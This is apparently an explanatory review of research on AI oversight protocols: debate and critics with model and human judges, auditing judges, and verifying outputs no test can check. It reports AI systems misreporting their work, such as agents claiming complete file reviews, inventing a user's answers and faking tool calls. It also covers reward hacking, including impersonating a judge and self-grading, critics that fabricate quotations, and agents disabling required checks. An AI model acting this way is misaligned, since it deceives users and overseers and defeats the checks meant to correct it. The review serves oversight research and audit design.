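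| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges but had no measurable effect on the other two. For those two, the experiment was large enough to reliably detect a gain of about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from fewer false acceptances, while false rejections changed little. The published counts imply that the Opus judge accepted about 70 percent of wrong answers after consultancy and 47 percent after debate. The corresponding figures are about 49 and 22 percent for the Gemini judge, and 61 and 33 percent for the larger Qwen judge. Even after debate, nearly one in four of the answers that the Opus judge accepted was wrong.

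A proposer's defence helped the judge recognise good answers but also made bad ones more convincing. On the puzzles, the defence reduced the Opus judge's false rejections from 21.0 to 2.5 percent of all verdicts, but raised its false acceptances from 16.0 to 27.7 percent. A second consultant was no substitute for a critic. In preliminary tests on code, adding the second consultant made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smallest judge's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

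Rebuttals had no measurable effect where debate worked. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. With the larger Qwen models, the opening alone cost about 2.1 cents per problem, compared with 3.5 cents for consultancy and 5.9 cents for a full debate, not counting the cost of producing the answer.

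### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They measured checking by the verification rate, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own work, such as tracing the code. The macro-F1 values in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published counts.

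| Debaters and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Verification without a critic | Verification with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.74 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
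| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Whether debate helps depends on how the critic compares with the particular judge. The generator-verifier gap doesn't predict it, since all the debater models were better at judging answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

Adding a critic made the two weakest judges check less. The prompt for the code tasks told judges to trace at least one example before deciding, so an instruction to verify is not enough. In the one published gpt-oss transcript, the critic opened with only the verdict "DISAGREE" and no reasons, which gave the judge nothing specific to check. If this was typical, the critic's format may explain some of the drop in checking.

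The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiments can't show whether meeting only one would have been enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so with only five pairings, their success could be due to general ability rather than the critic's advantage over the judge.

These results are also hard to apply to oversight because, in the successful pairings, the judge did about as well as it would have by copying the critic's verdict. After reading the critic's opening, the three judges were wrong in 11.3, 9.2 and 20.0 percent of cases, while the critics were wrong in 10.7, 9.1 and 21.9 percent. A team that trusted the critic could therefore have skipped the judge. The judge becomes useful when the critic might mislead it, but these experiments did not test deliberately misleading critics.

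A cooperative format may suit judges who struggle to evaluate arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a protocol in which two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. Compared with debate, it improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The paper suggests that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict itself. A consensus also offers less protection if both models share a mistake.

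### The tree problem and the n = 0 objection

Elasky and colleagues illustrate success and failure with two programming cases, but the full transcripts they published contradict their summaries on important points.

In the successful case, the task is to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, since the root's subtree then has *n* nodes and the others have one each. The proposer's program rejects only totals below *n*, so for *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

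When the judge saw only the answer, it retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it traced *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found the contradiction and rejected the program. According to the summary, the critic pointed out the lower bound, but in the transcript the critic agrees with the proposer throughout. In its private reasoning, which appeared in its message, the critic works out the bound and recognises that the program may fail, then writes, "I must defend the Proposer's solution as presented". It argued against its own finding because the protocol didn't let a critic change sides.

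The judge may have got the bound from this leaked reasoning, since the proposer's reply mentions one of the inputs discussed there. Either way, the judge's own trace shows that it caught the error. The published puzzle case is similar. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two places, but dismissed the concern and agreed with the answer. The judge went back to the training examples, saw that the input appeared only once in each output, and rejected the grid, in which 165 of the 400 cells were wrong. A protocol that lets critics withdraw or report doubts might give the judge such clues more reliably.

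In the failed case, the task is to find how many grid points must be blocked to seal off a disc of radius *n*. The proposer's program rounds *n* up to a power of two and multiplies by four. This is right for the samples (*n* = 1, 2 and 3), but for *n* = 4 it prints 16 when the answer is 20. According to the summary, the critic correctly objected that the program fails at *n* = 0, and the judge invented a line of code that handles this case.

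The line is in the published program, which correctly prints 1 for *n* = 0. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but its speeches attacked different code that just prints 4*n*. The judge saw that the critic had misread the code, and then accepted the program with 99 percent confidence. For *n* = 10, the judge's table of checks lists 64 as both the program's output and the expected answer, but the correct answer is 56. The judge had taken the expected value from the formula it was supposed to be testing.

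Refuting a critic's objection does not show that the answer is correct. The judge also needs expected values that were worked out independently of the answer, and a table of check marks can hide the fact that the judge has no such values.

These discrepancies also affect the verification rates. Claude Opus alone reviewed the transcripts and scored the judges' behaviour, and the summaries draw on its review. Nobody had checked a sample of its scores by hand. A fall from 82 to 16 percent is probably too large to be a scoring error, but the exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table.

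### How much depends on the prompt and the judge

Part of the measured gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at working alone. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, and some judges responded by inventing faults. In one case described by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it because of a negative array index, even though the previous line prevented that index from being used.

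The researchers reran the judge on the same transcripts without the sceptical instructions, then repeated both runs with a stronger judge. The table gives macro-F1 for the Qwen3.5-122B debaters.

| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
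| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

With the simpler prompt, debate's gain over consultancy for the smaller judge fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, entirely because consultancy improved. The lower figure is the better estimate for this pairing. The researchers didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains could shrink too. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four protocols, partly because that judge produced more verdicts that a program couldn't read.

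The stronger judge almost caught up without any help. It gained 3.3 points from full debate over consultancy with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. It still did 4.6 to 5.7 points better when it read the critic's opening than when it saw only the answer. A team with access to a better judge should therefore try it before building a debate, and then test whether adding one critique helps.

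### People as judges

The ideal test of debate for human oversight would use judges who can't do the task at all. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt with five people who had no programming experience. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the real output with help from one or two models.

In the first pilot, with GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, with harder functions and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. These samples are too small to compare the protocols, since 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true accuracy between about 44 and 97 percent.

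The project's author also considers the setting invalid because a lone consultant assigned the wrong answer should often fool someone who can't program, but these models were poor liars. One defended a wrong count by appealing to the function's "metaphorical analysis" of sentences. Claude 3 Opus often refused to mislead or switched sides on easy questions, and the honest models also made mistakes on harder ones. The pilots are therefore weak evidence of how debate would work against a model that could deceive well.

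A larger study had more encouraging results for people, though its tasks did not involve code. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The share of people who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. Consultancy brought no improvement.

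An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options, so a single judge of this kind would be a poor filter. With weighted votes from several people, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to argue for a falsehood. Their judges also had no code to trace or grid to inspect. A claim about the history of supersonic aircraft is harder to verify from a transcript than a claim that a program fails on a particular input. This may help explain why people's accuracy was still low after the debate.

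### Critics in code review

A human code reviewer can use the same kind of critic. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for model-written code in 2024. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a better model doesn't automatically make review easier.

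In the May 2026 counts for the contest problems, the Qwen3.5-122B critic disagreed with about 73 percent of wrong programs and 5 percent of right ones. About 26 percent of the programs were wrong, so only 15 percent of the objections a reviewer would have to check concerned a correct program.

If only 5 percent of a team's changes contained a bug, a critic with the same error rates would object to 36 faulty changes and 45 sound ones in every 1,000. More than half of its objections would be false alarms. Ordinary software changes also differ from contest problems, so a team has to measure these rates on its own code.

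Objections are more useful when the critic gives a specific input. Elasky and colleagues found that critics rarely invented faults in ARC answers, where a false rule conflicts with the examples, but did so in 3.0 to 10.7 percent of code cases. An invented trace of a program looks plausible to a judge who only reads it. If the team can run the code, testing it on the critic's input shows what the program actually does. Such a test would have shown immediately that the blocked-points program handles *n* = 0. Someone still has to know what the program should do, which is easy for an empty list but much harder for an unfamiliar algorithm.

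### Critics that learn to win

The critics in these experiments were not trained to persuade a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward and never using the correct answers.

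Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the model's solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

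The critic also learned tricks for winning debates. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. When the judge was weakened by limiting it to very short answers without reasoning first, the critic fabricated quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem.

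Rebuttals from the proposer helped the weakened judge stay more reliable in that last setting, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge without rebuttals. With the standard judge, rebuttals made no difference, as in the May 2026 experiments. A protocol should probably include a rebuttal if its critic has been rewarded for winning or if the judge is very weak.

The same pressure can arise without training if a system generates many critiques and keeps the most persuasive one. Kenton and colleagues cite experiments by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic improved accuracy but selecting more persuasive critiques added little. None of this work shows how well a judge would do against a much stronger model trying to deceive it. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues used four games to estimate how the success of oversight changes with the difference in ability between the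 overseer and the system it oversees. Debate did best for a given difference, but every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger, so an audit is valid only for the models it tested.

### Auditing the critic and the judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage and reading some transcripts before using debate. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following procedure:

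1. Collect answers to tasks that resemble the real work and have reliable verdicts. In an earlier pilot on BigCodeBench, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90 percent with debate and 30 percent without it. The researchers traced this to the mismatches between descriptions and tests that they later corrected in BCB+.
2. Have the judge rule on each answer alone, and have the critic agree or disagree. If the critic isn't clearly more accurate, improve the critic or use the judge without it.
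3. Show the judge the critic's opening and count false acceptances and false rejections again. Compare the result with a stronger judge working alone and with the critic's own verdicts.
4. Plant misleading critiques. Attach a false objection to some correct answers and a confident endorsement to some wrong ones. A judge who really checks should usually resist both, while one who copies the critic will fail.
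5. Have a person read a sample of transcripts, including cases where the verdict was right. The reader should look for a new input, a trace of the actual code, and an expected value that comes from the task.

Judging by the spread in the May 2026 results, a team can reliably detect a difference of about 12 points of macro-F1 with 120 puzzles, and a difference of about 5 points with nearly 1,000 problems. With 50 labelled tasks, it could detect only a very large advantage, though it could still learn a lot from the transcripts.

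If the critic is accurate but the judge doesn't check its claims, more rounds of debate are unlikely to help. The team can ask the critic for a specific failing input and have the judge compare it with the proposer's account, or send the objection to a person. If the judge still copies the critic, the protocol is no more trustworthy than the critic alone.

The team should repeat the audit whenever it changes a model or a prompt. Between audits, it can watch for shorter explanations from the judge and a rising acceptance rate. These changes don't prove that the judge has stopped checking, but they are good reasons to label a new sample of answers and test the judge again. As Kenton and colleagues' model learned to exploit its judge, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

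## Handling outputs that nothing available can check

A critic can't help a judge who can't check its objections. If the output also has no adequate specification and no program can test it, none of the protocols described so far can show whether it is right. This is normal for design documents and research plans. It also happens in ordinary coding tasks, such as when a model claims that its restructured code will be easier to maintain.

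### Recognising such outputs

One sign that an output can't be checked is that the verifier returns "unknown" for the most important claim. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a task that asked for outlines of cells in images. Checking the outlines required an image-segmentation model that the test environment couldn't run, so the system left every candidate unverified.

Another sign is that judges agree about as often as they would by chance. Two judges who each accept 70 percent of outputs at random will agree on 58 percent of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If two real judges with the same acceptance rates agree on 60 percent, at least one of them is probably guessing.

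If some cases have known answers, the team can measure the judges' accuracy on them. *BadScientist* (2025) had language models try to detect fabricated research papers. In one setup, OpenAI's o3 flagged 82 percent of the fabricated papers but also 45 percent of the others, while GPT-4.1 flagged none. Newer models may do better.

Requirements that no test covers are harder to notice because the tests still pass. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* argues that SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro measure whether code works but not whether it is good. To look for such gaps, METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, had people judge whether agents' code changes could be merged without substantial extra work, then compared those judgments with the test results. A team can review a sample of its own passing changes in the same way and note every reason not to merge them.

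### Recording "not checked" as its own result

Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 outputs, passes 540, rejects 60 and returns "unknown" for 400. Of these, 10 of the passed outputs and 120 of the unknowns are wrong. If the team's software treats "no violation found" as a pass, it reports 940 passes, and 14 percent of them are wrong. Among the 540 that the verifier passed, only 2 percent are wrong. Counting the 400 unknowns as failures would be safer, but it would misreport 280 good outputs as bad.

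The team should therefore report both the share of outputs that the verifier could check (60 percent here) and the error rate among those it passed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that researchers judge a system that may abstain by its error rate on the cases it answers. A system can make that rate very low by answering only easy cases, so the share it answers matters too. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) examines the trade-off between the two on medical questions.

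Recording why a check produced no verdict also helps. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* marks a check "unavailable" if the environment lacks something it needs, and "failed" if it crashed or ran out of time. Rerunning may fix a failed check but not an unavailable one. If every check that ran passed but a necessary one was unavailable, the output is marked "partial". If the only evidence for an output comes from the agent's own record of its work, the output remains "unverified" until a check examines the delivered result.

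A language model acting as judge may still give a verdict without evidence. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) tells its judge that an agent's claims are not proof, and the software changes a verdict to "unknown" if it cites no valid evidence. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has the model label each verdict with its source, ranked from running code (strongest) to the model's own memory (weakest), so later readers can judge how far to trust a "confirmed" verdict.

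### Abstaining, escalating or releasing with a warning

In the example, abstaining on all 400 unchecked outputs prevents 120 errors but also withholds 280 correct outputs. This is worthwhile only if a wrong output does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. *interwhen* abstains after repeated violations, but a policy for unchecked outputs must allow abstention even when no check has found a violation.

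Escalating the 400 outputs would take 100 hours of a person's time at 15 minutes each, and that time is wasted if the reviewer can't judge them either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that large volumes of AI-generated work may pressure reviewers to hurry and miss more mistakes. The request should list the claims that lack a check, and the form should include "I can't tell" as an answer, because a busy reviewer who can only choose "approve" or "reject" may approve an output they can't judge.

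The policy also needs a default for when nobody replies. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting customer records, the default should be to do nothing.

An option that takes less work is to release the output with a warning that nobody has checked it. This suits a first draft that the user will rewrite anyway. It is riskier when the output feeds into other work, because the next person or program may receive it without the warning.

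### Making part of the task checkable

A team can sometimes ask for a different output that is easier to check, such as one with a certificate, which is extra evidence that lets someone confirm a claim quickly. Suppose a model's output is that no staff rota can satisfy a hospital's rules. Confirming this directly could mean searching through millions of rotas. If the output also includes the fact that Friday night requires three nurses with intensive-care training and the hospital employs only two, a manager can check the claim in a minute. However, some true claims have no short certificate.

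The team can also search for a counterexample. In one case from *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, an agent had to write a fast routine for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, which together must satisfy an equation given in the task. The routine passed the benchmark, whose correctness tests tried only one matrix of each size. After testing 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a 2 × 2 matrix for which the routine's answer violated the equation. The agent's own stress test had already reported a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix, but the agent delivered the code anyway.

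An unsuccessful search would not have proved the routine correct. The search also needs a rule for what counts as failure, which the equation provided here.

If the task has no such rule, the team can divide the work into smaller claims, some of which may have one. The choice of claims then matters a lot. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, one agent writes the acceptance conditions from the task alone, without seeing the candidate answer, so the answer can't influence it to lower the standard to "the provided tests pass". Another agent looks for a case that would meet every condition but fail the task, or fulfil the task but break a condition.

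Suppose a company asks an agent to "make the invoices page less confusing". The agent rewrites the page and reports that it is much clearer. No program can test that claim, but the company can ask the agent for narrower claims and look for a way to check each one.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The new page shows the same totals | Run both versions on 10,000 old invoices | Passed |
| Users can still do everything they could before | Search for an action on the old page that the new one lacks | Failed: the export button is missing |
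| The page works with a screen reader | Automatic scan, then a test by a blind user | Partial: only the scan has run |
| Customers find the page less confusing | None before release | Not checked |

The agent can restore the button, and someone can arrange the missing test. The claim in the last row is still what the company asked for, and passing the other three would show only that the new page is reasonably safe to try. The company could test the last claim by showing the page to a few customers and timing how long they take to find an old invoice, but it would have to recruit them and wait for the results.

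Whoever made the request should approve the list of claims. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that language models often add requirements that were not in the task. When the same model call both wrote the criteria and scored the work, it tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done.

Dividing and checking work this way is also slow. With *Agent-as-a-Verifier* checking its claims, a coding agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long.

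### Comparing the agent's report with its logs

Even if nobody can judge the quality of an agent's work, a program or a person can often check whether the agent did what it reported doing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench to measure how often agents' reports fail this check. They gave agents based on 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

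A program searched the logs for lines that occur in only one file. If at least one such line had reached the agent, the file counted as read. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the agents' reports on those incomplete reviews with the list of unread files:

| What the report said about coverage | Share of incomplete reviews |
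|---|---|
| Claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 19.6% |

About four in five incomplete reviews were misleading. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 5, at 59 percent, and highest for GPT-5.6-luna, at 96 percent. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate to subagents led them to read more files, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

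The researchers had planted defects in the files, and these omissions led agents to miss more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that disclosed the gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

The benchmark probably overstates how often this happens in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Their method is still useful elsewhere. A team can have a program use the logs to list the files an agent read and attach that list to the report, instead of asking the agent.

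Two studies of SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, found very different rates of misreporting. Zhang (August 2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Severe overselling, meaning seriously misleading statements about the work, occurred in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's. Severe monitor evasion, such as disabling a required check without permission, occurred in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions and almost never in Transluce's. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports from SWE-chat.

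Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Yang and colleagues included any unsupported claim about the work, such as a wrong count of new files. Zhang's figures cover only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences. Under the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judge, Claude Opus 5, should call a case severe only if the transcript contains strong evidence. The study also acknowledges that omissions are hard to catch and that almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from one user's sessions.

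In one severe case, an agent had to ask a user 16 questions about a planned feature, but the question tool was broken and returned no answers. The agent invented the answers, saved them as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as final, and presented a summary. Anyone comparing the file with the log could have seen that the user had made none of those decisions.

Other false claims are harder to spot because they accompany real work. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the changes to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check had examined the previous version. A reviewer should ask which version the evidence applies to and what conditions the test covered. A better report would separate what the agent tested from what "remains to be checked",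 in the words of the paper's example.

A model can make many of these comparisons. Yang and colleagues' detector checks each claim against the log. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

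This assumes that the log is accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log. Even if the agent's report is accurate, its work may be poor, since it can read every file and still misunderstand what it read.

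### Having experts review a random sample

A team that can't check every output can have experts review a random sample. If they review 300 outputs and find no errors, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent the chance of finding no errors would be only 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. When reviewers find no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 reviews. If the experts find three errors in 300 outputs, the limit rises to about 2.6 percent.

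The calculation assumes that the experts notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2 percent, and if they notice one in ten, it is about 10 percent. The team can estimate this share by secretly adding outputs with known errors to the sample. That won't reveal errors that nobody knows how to recognise, and the audit provides no limit for those.

The sample should come from the unchecked outputs. If these make up a tenth of the total, a sample of 300 from all outputs will include only about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 contains an error, the error rate among unchecked outputs could still be as high as about 10 percent.

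Results from a sample apply to future outputs only if those outputs resemble the sampled ones. Even then, an error rate just under 1 percent would mean nearly 10,000 errors in a million outputs, and the sample can't rule out a rare, disastrous error. Reviewing 300 outputs at half an hour each takes 150 hours.

Experts can also review a sample of runs to measure how accurate an automatic judge is. For *SCALECUA* (2026), experts reviewed 160 runs by agents that operate ordinary software, ten from each application area. The automatic judge agreed with them on 82.5 percent of the runs. A sample of this size puts the overall agreement between about 76 and 88 percent, but ten runs per area are too few to show which areas the judge handles badly.

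### Whether methods from code and logic carry over

Researchers disagree about how well protocols developed on code and logic will work on tasks like these. Optimists think the subject matters less than the method, which replaces one large judgement with many small ones. A person who can't evaluate a research plan may still be able to check whether a cited experiment used a control group.

Rosset and colleagues' verifier for agents that use websites supports this view. It divides each task into separate criteria, finds the most relevant screenshots for each, and gives separate scores for how well the agent worked and whether it succeeded. It agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. It wrongly counted between 1 and 8 percent of failures as successes, compared with at least 22 and 45 percent for two earlier verifiers. It also used a newer language model, which may account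 for part of the improvement.

However, web tasks are easier to judge than research or design. People may disagree about whether an agent succeeded if it booked the right restaurant through the wrong website, but they can see that it made the booking. Rosset and colleagues also needed three weeks of experiments to develop the verifier, testing each version against human verdicts. This method only works if people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

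Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this is a different kind of problem. They consider tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. Dividing up the task helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but some parts, such as an experiment's relevance to the system, may still be too hard to judge.

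Combining the parts is also difficult because their errors may be related. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 30 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 6 in a million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 30 percent chance of being false, that chance rises to 30 percent. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols, including debate, have no good way to handle this.

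The reviewers in *BadScientist* show a simpler failure to combine judgements. They often flagged possible misconduct in a paper and then recommended accepting it.

Agents may also be more likely to game an evaluation when the task is open-ended. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The models gamed the evaluation in 30.5 percent of runs on open-ended tasks, compared with 2.9 percent on tasks that required a specific piece of working code. In one open-ended task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

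Longer tasks may have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which *SpecBench* (2026) reprints, the share of cases with reward hacking rose from 26.4 percent after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

Training results also suggest limits to transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that rewarding models with a verifier soon stopped improving their open-ended answers, whatever prompts they trained on. Further gains required a reward model, a model trained to score answers. This evidence is indirect because the study measured answer quality and did not test oversight protocols.

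The procedures are therefore more likely to carry over than their measured error rates. A team can divide a research report into claims and compare them with the logs, as it would for code, but it shouldn't assume the judge will be equally accurate.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying out protocols on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would use the protocol to reach a verdict, which the researchers would compare with the experts' verdict. Researchers could also use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. Like the experiments on code and logic, both kinds of test need someone who knows the right answer.
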